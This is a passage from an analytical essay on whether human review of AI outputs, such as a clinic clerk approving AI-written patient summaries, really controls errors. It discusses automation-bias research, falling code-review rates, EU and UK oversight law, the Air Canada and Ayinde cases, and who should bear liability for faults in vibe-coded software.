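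The paper deliberately leaves open how fully each condition must be met. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, staff may only need to be able to disregard the ranking. The conditions are therefore more useful as a checklist than as a way to measure control.

### A clerk, an expert and the clinic's manager

The table applies this checklist to three people who might each appear to be in control.

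| Person | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk who approves 400 summaries a day | Can refuse any summary | Has too little time | Hard to sustain | Probably, at least at first |
| Expert who sees errors but cannot stop the system | None | Good | Yes | Yes |
| Manager who tests the application but cannot read its code | Can switch it off but not repair it | Limited to what she can observe | Yes | Yes, but she wants her project to succeed |

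If the clerk works for eight hours without a break, she has 72 seconds for each of the 400 summaries. Suppose comparing a summary with the patient's message takes three minutes. She can then check 160 and has to approve the other 240 unread. If 2% of the summaries leave out something important, eight a day are faulty, and a random selection of 160 will include about three of them. Every booking needs her approval, but she can correct fewer than half of the errors, however hard she concentrates.

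The expert might be a cardiologist who notices that the summaries often omit chest symptoms but can only send comments to an inbox that nobody reads. She knows far more than the clerk but prevents less harm. Her lack of power may also affect how she sees her role. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the drone's crash. Feeling less knowledgeable could discourage an expert from speaking up, even if she knows just as much.

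The manager can't read code, but reading it wouldn't tell her which summaries are incomplete. She can control the bookings if she tests the summaries on real messages with a clinician's help. But until an expert checks the database's permissions, she has little control over who can read the records.

The clinic manager's intentions also conflict, because every fault she finds delays a tool that would save her receptionist a morning's work. Sterz and colleagues warn of such role conflicts, for example when a personnel manager has to guard against unfair hiring while also picking the candidates who look best.

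### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite one's own contrary evidence. *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports a laboratory study of this bias in which forty clinicians looked for torn ligaments in scans of 200 knees, with and without help from an AI system. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with the AI's help, and it affected clinicians at every level of expertise.

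The AI prevented many more errors than it caused, which is easy to miss from this figure alone. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that the clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% without the AI to 96.4% with it. Out of 1,000 diagnoses, about 128 would be wrong without the AI and 36 with it, and automation bias would account for about 16 of those 36.

Wang and colleagues also estimated that automation bias would fall by 41.7% if the software withheld the AI's opinion in cases where it was most likely to mislead. The estimate comes from a statistical model of the clinicians' decisions, so it still needs to be tested in a trial.

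Automation bias looks worse when researchers examine only the cases where the AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

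The researchers decided how often the suggestions would be wrong, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how often a real product would mislead its users. But having the evidence in front of them didn't protect the radiologists from wrong suggestions, and the clinic's doctor, who may see only the summary, has even less protection.

Warnings and explanations may not help much either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even when told the system was unreliable. JAMA's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) describes a randomised study of hospital clinicians from 13 American states. A standard AI model improved their diagnoses, but a systematically biased one made them worse. Image-based explanations of the biased model's output didn't prevent the harm.

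These experiments tested advice about images or patients' diagnoses, not summaries written by a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent text makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. Steyvers and colleagues found that people trust longer explanations more, which gives the idea some support, although their participants weren't clinicians judging patients.

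### Whether the reviewer improves on the AI

The knee study compared clinicians with and without AI. Whether a person who reviews an AI system's output improves on the AI alone is a separate question. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Measured against that baseline, performance tended to fall when the AI was better than the person and to rise when it wasn't. It also fell in tasks that involved making a decision and rose in tasks that involved creating something.

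The average sounds worse than it is, because a combination can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than the person alone. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, an AI system 90%, and the two together 85%. The doctor has improved, but her review would be a failure as oversight, because she has overruled more right answers than wrong ones. Review is therefore most promising where the reviewer knows something that the system doesn't. A doctor may know, for example, that a patient never complains without good reason.

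Sterz and colleagues describe a different way to divide the work between software and people, in which the software offers a short list of answers that has a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the list has only one entry, the software proceeds alone, and otherwise a person chooses from the list. On some tasks, people who chose from such a list were more accurate than people who could choose any answer.

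### When output grows faster than review

Programmers leave unusually good records of review. A colleague normally examines a developer's change to a program before the team accepts it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) is a study of a company that had told its developers to double their output with AI. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automatic AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

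Changes per developer rose to about 1.8 times their earlier number. If that increase and the review figures describe the same period, then for every 100 changes made before the order, about 180 were made after it. People reviewed 89 of the 100 and about 122 of the 180. The number of reviewed changes therefore rose by over a third, but the number of unreviewed changes rose about fivefold, from 11 to about 58.

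The company accepted about the same share of changes as before. As the paper notes, this is little evidence of quality, because a more lenient review would also let changes through. The number of changes that undid earlier ones grew by a factor of 1.4, more slowly than the total number of changes. That is mildly reassuring, but a team only undoes mistakes that somebody has noticed, and a fault that exposes patients' records might go unnoticed for months.

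When people did review AI-written changes, they seem to have examined them closely. These changes received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of the five coding agents it studied also attracted more comments than human ones, although teams accepted them faster on average. The paper takes the extra comments as a sign that reviewers were more engaged, but the changes could also have needed more correction.

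*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted changes to open-source projects closed without an explicit review. Contributors who were not responsible for the code made about two thirds of these changes. Projects approved their work faster and with less scrutiny than that of core members, although one would expect an outsider's code to need more checking.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and the review rate for AI changes typically differed by 8.1 percentage points. The difference disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors caused most of it. Among what the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once,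 the share of changes reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In projects that stayed active throughout, it fell to about 40%.

All these figures count reviews rather than understanding. A clerk who clicked "approve" 400 times a day would have a review rate of 100%.

### Reassurance or safeguard

Wilson and colleagues use the word "humanwashing" for descriptions that make an AI system look safe by mentioning a "human in the loop" without saying what that person does or achieves. They draw on Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight allow public agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, adds that outsiders can observe only procedures, such as whether an organisation has appointed and trained someone, and that these are poor evidence of whether that person could catch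 an error. Bauer runs a compliance firm and has a commercial interest in the subject, but the clerk's perfect review rate illustrates his point.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept much of this criticism. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no means of doing so. They propose designing oversight better, with assigned roles, trained staff, enough time and suitable tools. They also want different people to handle each of three tasks: reviewing single outputs, looking for patterns across many outputs, and checking that the organisation follows its rules. Someone who sees one summary at a time is unlikely to notice that omissions have become more common.

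The evidence for particular improvements is mixed. BrainFacts reports that in hiring, reminding people that they were responsible for the final decision didn't reduce their reliance on bad advice, but showing them several ratings of a candidate instead of one overall score helped. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who practised on a system's errors became better at finding them. They also report that making people think about a case before deciding partly counters the influence of the AI's answer, although people then like the system less. They note that the benefits of such measures have varied between studies.

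Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, watched what people do when they have too much to review. They gave specialists in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check 82 AI-graded student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of answer that the AI graded badly, or concentrating on borderline cases.

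The study used a series of workshops with four small groups to explore how participants experienced the task, not how many errors each approach caught. Still, the clerk with 400 summaries faces the same problem. She could read 160 well-chosen summaries instead of 160 random ones, but someone would first have to know where the application tends to fail, and people and models often predict that poorly.

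Wilson and colleagues suggest asking whether there is any evidence that the human in the process has an effect. To gather some, a clinician at the clinic could take 20 old messages, write a summary of each that leaves out something important, and mix these summaries into the clerk's normal work, with a safeguard to prevent real bookings. If the clerk catches eight, her true rate of catching such omissions probably lies between about 20% and 65%. Even at 65%, she would miss more than a third. If she knows that some summaries are tests, she may also read more carefully than usual, so the result could still overstate how many she normally catches.

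## What the law and professional rules require

Suppose the clinic is in the European Union and its clerk approves every summary. The clinic could meet one legal duty and still fail another. A law might require only that a person take part, and the clerk's clicks would satisfy it. It might instead require effective review, which she can't provide for the 240 summaries a day she has no time to read. Or it might let the clinic choose its own method and determine who pays if a patient is harmed.

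### Providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, places most of its duties on the providers and deployers of AI systems. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, reproduces its definitions of both terms. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not anyone pays. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

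The European Commission's FAQ page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, explains this exception. The Act does not cover someone who makes deepfakes for her own social media account, but she is a deployer if she regularly earns money that way. Employees who follow their employer's instructions are not separate deployers, so in the example the deployer is the clinic, not its manager.

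The exclusion for personal use in Article 2(10), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers only the duties of deployers. A hobbyist who publishes an AI application under her own name, even free of charge, may still be a provider.

The clinic is probably a provider too, because it had its application developed and uses it under its own name. But *provider* is harder to apply than *deployer*. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that the definition leaves open how much control makes someone a provider when another party develops the system. The manager decided what the application was for but made no decisions about how it works.

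The Act also applies only if the finished application is an AI system. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content, recommendations or decisions. The clinic's summaries fit this definition, but a booking calendar that follows fixed rules would not, even if an AI had written all its code. Many vibe-coded applications are therefore ordinary software in law, and their security defects fall under other rules.

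### Oversight of high-risk systems

The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use, for example in hiring, education or emergency patient triage. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside safety assessment under EU laws listed in Annex I, such as the law on medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act that July, lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks these duties address.

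Article 14 governs design, so it is mainly the provider's concern. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires a system that people can effectively oversee while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
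- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

This list has much in common with the conditions that Sterz and colleagues derived, especially causal power and epistemic access, but it is weaker on self-control. A provider can make staff aware of automation bias with an on-screen warning, but clinicians in one experiment followed wrong advice even after a warning. Article 14 also sets no limit on how many outputs one person may review in a day. It specifies a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities.

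Article 15 also requires providers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions. The clinic would then know how many errors to expect, but not which summaries contain them.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the system's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities.

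"Support" could reasonably include enough time, in which case a clinic that gives its clerk 72 seconds per summary would be in breach. But there is no agreed way to test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system well enough, as an open problem. An inspector would need something like the test with planted omissions to learn whether the clinic's overseer catches errors, and neither article requires such a test.

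### Later dates and a weaker duty to train

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the amendment to 27 July 2026. The European Parliament and Council explain that the duties were postponed because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

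Systems already on the market or in service on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems intended for use by public authorities are the one exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

This exemption suits a machine that leaves the factory in its final form better than the clinic's application. The manager can change the application by typing a sentence, and the model that writes the summaries may change without her doing anything. The amendment doesn't settle whether replacing the model without changing the interface is a significant change in design.

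Article 4 of the AI Act already applies to every provider and deployer, whatever the risk. It originally required them to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to "support the development" of that literacy, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. Lawmakers cited the burden on smaller companies as one reason for the change. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes the new wording as seemingly less strict.

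For the clinic, this might mean an hour of training in which the receptionist and the doctor compare faulty summaries with the original messages. The clinic could have complied even if they learned little from it.

### AI-written text for the public

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act has required deployers to disclose that AI generated or altered a text if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The European Commission gives politics, public services, justice, public health and consumer safety as examples. Deployers don't have to disclose this if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

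The review must address the substance of the text, so correcting the spelling isn't enough. The Commission expects the reviewer to have relevant knowledge and professional judgement, or to be a responsible editor who can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication.

A publisher now has to either label each such text or review it properly. Suppose a local newspaper has an AI write reports of council meetings from the minutes. It can publish them unread with a clear label, or it can leave the label off if an editor checks each report against the minutes and the newspaper accepts legal responsibility. A sensible publisher would record who checked what, because a regulator may ask. Publishers do not have to label articles from before August.

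The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explains these terms more fully. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that, unlike the Act, the guidelines are not binding and the accompanying code of practice is voluntary. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The amendment gave some providers until December to add machine-readable marks to AI output, but deployers got no such delay, according to VdA, a Portuguese law firm.

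Article 50(4) encourages review but requires neither review nor accuracy. If a competent editor misses an invented quotation, the text still needs no label. Readers therefore can't infer from a missing label that a person wrote the text or that its facts are right.

### Decisions that a computer makes alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Automated decisions that use health data need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial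 public interest.

Adding a person at the end of the process does not always avoid Article 22. The EU's Court of Justice limited this approach in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone credit after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA for their likelihood of repaying. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the consumer would have no effective protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency could deny making a decision.

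A receptionist who approves bookings after reading only the summaries also draws strongly on them. But a court might not extend the SCHUFA ruling to summaries, because they restate what a patient wrote, whereas SCHUFA's score predicted a person's behaviour. It is also unclear whether a routine appointment in two weeks has a "similarly significant" effect. It doesn't for a patient who only needs tablets, but it probably does for one whose chest feels tight on the stairs, and the summary left that symptom out.

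The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR, with effect from February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may make most such decisions if they tell the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions remain for health data.

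The British statute doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider how far profiling determined the decision. Ministers can issue regulations about the term. In its long-standing guidance, the UK's data protection regulator asks whether someone reviews the decision before it takes effect and has discretion to change it. The clerk has that discretion over all 400 summaries, but she reviews only 160.

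California's privacy agency brought rules into force in January 2026 that define human involvement more exactly. A person counts as involved in a decision only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. If nobody meets these conditions and the decision significantly affects someone's access to work, housing, credit, education or healthcare, the business must give notice beforehand, explain the decision on request and usually offer a way to opt out. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

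Under this test, anything the clerk approved without reading would be an automated decision, whatever her job title. But California's privacy law generally covers only larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data, and it exempts much medical information. The rules therefore probably wouldn't apply to a small clinic there, even though they describe its problem best.

### Professionals and businesses that answer for the output

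The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duty to check their work to what they produce with AI. A lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, and how much of its output she must verify depends on the tool and the task. She must also protect clients' confidences and correct false statements to a court. The opinion is advisory because each state disciplines its own lawyers, but most states base their rules on the association's model rules.

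In one of its examples, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all. She can first compare some of the summaries with the contracts and, if those summaries are accurate, rely on the tool for the rest.

The opinion doesn't specify how large that test must be. If a lawyer checks the summaries of 50 randomly chosen contracts and finds no errors, as many as 6% of all the summaries could still plausibly be faulty. That may be acceptable for a first survey of a company's leases but not for a search for one dangerous clause.

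In *Ayinde*, a June 2025 ruling on two cases, an English court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it, even if somebody else did the research. In one case, a housing dispute, a barrister had cited five decisions that don't exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 citations were to invented decisions. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that others could face prosecution for contempt of court.

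The judges also wrote that guidance alone was not enough, and that the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers had to take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that lawyers comply. A managing partner who has only circulated a memo may therefore have failed in her own duty, even if a junior colleague made the mistake. Such a strict duty is reasonable because checking whether a court decision exists takes minutes. It would be much harder to apply to a summary of symptoms, because there is no official database to check it against.

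Businesses can also be liable without any special rule about AI. In 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling to his grandmother's funeral. The airline's policy, which the chatbot's answer linked to, didn't allow this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal found that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

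The Air Canada decision doesn't bind other courts. Under its reasoning, an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could argue that it had taken reasonable care, even though one answer was wrong. The ruling didn't require Air Canada to have an employee read the chatbot's answers. The airline could choose its own safeguards, but it had to pay damages when they failed.

### Liability for defective software

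Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, an injured person must prove that a product was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. The directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, but not free open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it will apply to products that enter the market or service after that date. The 1985 rules, whose coverage of software was disputed, continue to apply to earlier products.

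A patient who has never seen the clinic's software would have difficulty proving her case, so a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if the defendant refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. No court has yet decided under this directive whether a model is defective if it omits an important symptom when summarizing, say, one message in a hundred. The manufacturer could argue that everyone knows summaries are incomplete, and the patient could argue that she can't be expected to bear that risk. The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm, mainly injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. Someone who had lost only money,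 as Moffatt had, would have to rely on other law.

### The clinic, the platform and the model developer

Most of the AI Act's duties depend on whether the clinic's application is high-risk. It would be high-risk if the clinic used it for emergency triage. It might also be high-risk if it counts as a medical device, because software that informs treatment decisions generally needs an outside assessment. However, EU law conditionally exempts devices that a health institution makes for its own use. If the application only handles bookings, it probably isn't high-risk. The Commission has published draft guidelines on this classification, and the Future of Privacy Forum expects the final version by August 2027.

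| Duty | Clinic | Platform | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy | Yes | Yes, for its own staff | Yes, for its own staff |
| Design for effective oversight | If high-risk, probably as provider | Only if it is the provider | Only if it is the provider |
| Assign competent overseers | If high-risk, as deployer | No | No |
| Explain known limitations | Only to others who use its system | If high-risk, unless it has ruled out such use | Yes, to those who build its model into a system |
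| Keep patients' data secure | Yes | Yes, for data it handles | Yes, for messages it handles |
| Compensate an injured patient under the new directive | Possibly, as manufacturer | Possibly, for a defective component | Possibly, for a defective component |

The GDPR applies most directly to the clinic. The clinic decides why and how to use the patients' data, so it must take reasonable steps to keep the data accurate and secure. A missing database rule could put the clinic in breach of that duty, even though the manager had never heard of such rules. A platform that hosts the data for the clinic has its own security duties. A patient can also require the clinic to fill in missing data about her, but she first has to know that the summary left something out.

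If the application is high-risk, the clinic would probably count as its provider and have to assess it, document it and design the oversight. A small clinic could hardly do this without help. The Act covers a similar case, in which someone changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the original provider must then cooperate with the new one, supply technical documentation, allow access for testing and disclose known limitations and failure modes. The July amendment added fines for original providers that refuse.

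But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A platform could put that prohibition in its terms of service and leave the manager to discover the failure modes herself. It is less clear whether the platform could rely on the prohibition while advertising to clinics.

Suppliers of models and tools for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and access the provider needs. This requirement is written for parties who negotiate, but the manager accepted standard terms with one click and may not know which models the platform uses. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the roles the Act assigns.

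If the application isn't high-risk, the AI Act doesn't require anyone to compare its summaries with the messages. Under national law, the doctor must still treat her patients with reasonable care, whatever tools she uses, and a court might find that she breached this duty by relying on unchecked summaries. But the duty is usually enforced only after a patient has been harmed and has complained.

The patient may also never learn that AI was involved. Providers must ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, but the European Commission limits this duty to systems designed for a genuine two-way exchange, and a message form probably doesn't qualify. Deployers must tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but this duty covers only the uses in Annex III, not medical devices. The GDPR requires the clinic to inform patients about significant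 decisions that a computer makes alone, but the clinic could argue that its receptionist approves every booking.

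## Who should bear the duty when users cannot foresee the errors

The law may hold the clinic answerable for a summary that nobody there could have recognized as wrong, but that doesn't settle whether the clinic should be answerable. Bearing the duty can mean taking precautions, accepting blame after an error, or paying for the harm. The same party needn't do all three, just as an insurer pays for fire damage it didn't cause.

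Two familiar cases can help test the arguments. In one, the treasurer of a sports club makes a budget spreadsheet whose formula for total spending leaves out the last six rows, so the club spends money it doesn't have. In the other, a homeowner hires a contractor to remove a wall between two rooms. The wall supported part of the floor above, and months later the ceiling falls on a guest. In the clinic's application, a summary omits a patient's tight chest, and a missing database rule lets strangers read the records.

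### The user chose to rely on it

The case for placing the duty on the user has three premises:

1. Whoever puts an output to use chooses to do so.
2. People answer for the foreseeable harm that their choices cause.
3. Everyone has heard that AI makes mistakes, so harm from those mistakes is foreseeable.

This works well for the treasurer if we replace "AI" with "spreadsheets". She chose to rely on the total, everyone knows formulas can be wrong, and she could have added up the column herself. Hardly anyone would blame the company that made the spreadsheet program.

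The argument fits the clinic less well. The manager chose the application, but her receptionist uses it because her job requires it, and the patients had no say. The premise about warnings also conflates knowing that some summaries will be faulty with knowing which ones. The manager can be practically certain that some will be faulty without being able to tell which. This gives her a reason to set up a check or limit what the application does, but it doesn't help the receptionist pick out a faulty summary.

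Negligence law, which compensates people for harm caused by someone's carelessness, doesn't usually require that the specific accident was foreseeable. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, repeats an example of two friends who drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. Most American courts would consider them equally negligent, because both exposed others to the same range of dangers. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) describes a gasoline explosion in which rodents played an improbable part. The court still imposed liability, because an explosion is the kind of accident people expect from gasoline.

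Knowing that some errors will occur can be enough to make a harm foreseeable, if the harm is of the kind one knew about. Much depends on how broadly one describes that kind. Abungu expects injured people to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to point to the particular chain of events. The warning "AI can make mistakes" covers both a misspelt name and a missed heart attack, and it suggests little beyond general caution. A warning that summaries sometimes leave out a second complaint suggests the obvious precaution of having somebody read the long messages. It seems fair to hold a user to a specific precaution only if she had some idea of what to guard against.

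The manager had only the broad warning, while the model developer tests its models and is more likely to know about the dropped complaints. The premise about foreseeable harm therefore applies to the developer at least as well as to the manager. Abungu uses the argument this way, proposing that American courts treat it as foreseeable that autonomous agents may injure people through malfunction, misuse or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended), even if nobody could have foreseen the particular failure. His proposal covers only physical and mental injury, and only agents that work with little or no supervision.

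*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) argues that lawyers, at least, can foresee more than they admit. In its example, a highly simplified language model drafts a legal brief. After six steps of correct analysis, the model begins to invent a court decision, at a point the researchers can calculate. The paper concludes that invented cases are a foreseeable result of how these models work. But the researchers could calculate that point only because they had chosen the model's numbers themselves, and no lawyer has those numbers for a commercial system. Lawyers already know that some briefs will contain an invented case, and the calculation adds little to that. It does illustrate how a run of good output can make a reader relax just before the error, as five good summaries did with the manager.

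### What a lay builder can still do

The manager can reply that she has no duty to check code because she is unable to, and nobody can have a duty to do what they are unable to do.

The reply is sound, but it removes only that one duty. She could still have kept the application offline, limited it to bookings without medical details, or paid someone to examine it.

In *An AI Vibe Coding Horror Story*, Brunner (2026) describes arriving for a medical appointment and hearing that the practice had built its own patient management system. Someone there had watched a video about how easy this was. They used a coding agent, imported all their patients' data and published the system on the internet. *Vibe Coding doesn't democratize software engineering*, by widal, reports that Brunner needed thirty minutes to gain full read and write access to every record. The people at the practice probably couldn't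 have found the flaw, but they could have kept using the commercial software that already existed for the same purpose.

A builder can also shut down an application after something goes wrong. *Vibe Coding: Practice, Performance, Productivity, and Risk* (2026) describes a founder without technical training who advertised that his paid service contained no handwritten code. Outsiders overran the service within two days, and he soon shut it down.

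The manager may answer that she didn't know she needed help. Ignorance usually excuses people, but not when they are to blame for it. Roughly, they are to blame if they had reason to suspect a problem, could have found out with reasonable effort, and didn't try. Restrepo and colleagues give the example of *Mata v. Avianca*, an American case in which lawyers filed a brief citing six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge punished the lawyers because they avoided finding out the truth after others had questioned the cases, and went on vouching for them, not because they had used ChatGPT.

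The manager is partly to blame for her ignorance about the database. She had never heard of row-level security, but she knew that the records were confidential and that she couldn't judge the code protecting them, so she had reason to know that she had left something unchecked. Her ignorance about the summaries is easier to excuse, because she believed she had checked them. She mistakenly treated five tidy messages as a test, but people generally judge AI systems from a few examples, and often wrongly.

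It also matters whether users are unable to recognise errors in principle or only in the time available. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) distinguishes AI tools that copy human abilities from tools that look for patterns beyond them. Anyone watching can tell when a car's vision system misses a bus, but even a careful doctor may be unable to recognise a wrong answer from a tool that predicts illness from patterns no doctor can see. Anyone can check the clinic's summaries by comparing them with the original messages. The receptionist can't do this for every message only because her employer hasn't given her the time.

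*Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) observes that non-technical users may lack both the skill and the incentive to examine generated code. Only the lack of skill is a reason to excuse them. The lack of incentive suggests that many builders won't ask for help, so a duty that falls on them alone may protect few patients. Dor Zvi, whose firm found thousands of exposed applications, told Axios that he doesn't think it feasible to educate the whole world about security. Builders could follow a simple rule without that education, such as asking an expert before storing patients' records, but somebody has to tell them the rule at the right moment. The platform is best placed to do so when they press "publish".

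### The party who can avoid the harm most cheaply

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that society should keep the total cost of accidents and of preventing them as low as possible. The party who can avoid a harm most cheaply is most likely to do so if it has to pay for the harm, so that party should pay even if it wasn't careless. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) ask more precisely which party is better placed to weigh the cost of an accident against the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the answer.

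They contrasted this with a test for carelessness that takes its name from Judge Learned Hand. It treats someone as careless if she omits a precaution for which:

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose an application like the clinic's has a 2% chance each year of a leak that would do €50,000 of harm. The expected annual loss is 0.02 × €50,000, or €1,000. An expert would charge €800 to examine the database, so by Hand's test the clinic is careless if it doesn't hire one. The platform is also careless if it doesn't run an automatic check, which would cost €5 per application. Under Calabresi's test, the platform should bear the cost, because its check is cheaper than the expert's.

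If the automatic check prevents only half the leaks, the remaining expected loss is €500, so paying the expert €800 is no longer worthwhile. A duty on the platform can therefore relieve the clinic of its own, although somebody must still pay for the remaining leaks.

These figures are invented, but some evidence suggests that platforms can act with little effort. Axios reports that some exposed applications it had viewed were no longer public a few days later, after the companies had learned of them. The builders may have made some of them private themselves.

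The omitted symptom is a harder case because nobody can easily prevent it. Reading all forty daily messages at three minutes each would take the doctor two hours. The platform would need clinicians to test its summaries on messages from every kind of practice. Under the 1972 test, the duty still falls on whoever can best decide whether the risk is worth taking. The clinic knows what a missed symptom could do to its patients and how useful it is to free a receptionist's morning. But it can decide sensibly only if it knows how often the summaries fail, and the developer or platform may have to tell it.

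Abungu reaches a similar conclusion about developers, but he argues from fault rather than cost. He says AI systems are opaque and unpredictable because developers chose accuracy and efficiency over designs that people can understand, so developers shouldn't escape liability by pointing to that unpredictability. He considers the objection that the whole industry builds models this way, and replies that courts have often found an industry's customs too careless. His alternatives include decision trees and systems of fixed rules, which would summarise patients' messages poorly, if at all. For this task, the developer could only sell an unpredictable product or sell none. Choosing to sell it is still a reason for the developer to bear some of the risk, but the developer is less at fault than if it had passed over a safer design.

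Platforms and developers can object that they don't know what people will use their products for. This objection is good for the omitted symptom, since the developer has never seen the clinic's messages, but weak for the database. A platform that hosts a table called "patients" can detect that the table holds patients' data, and it doesn't need to know anything about medicine to check whether outsiders can read the table.

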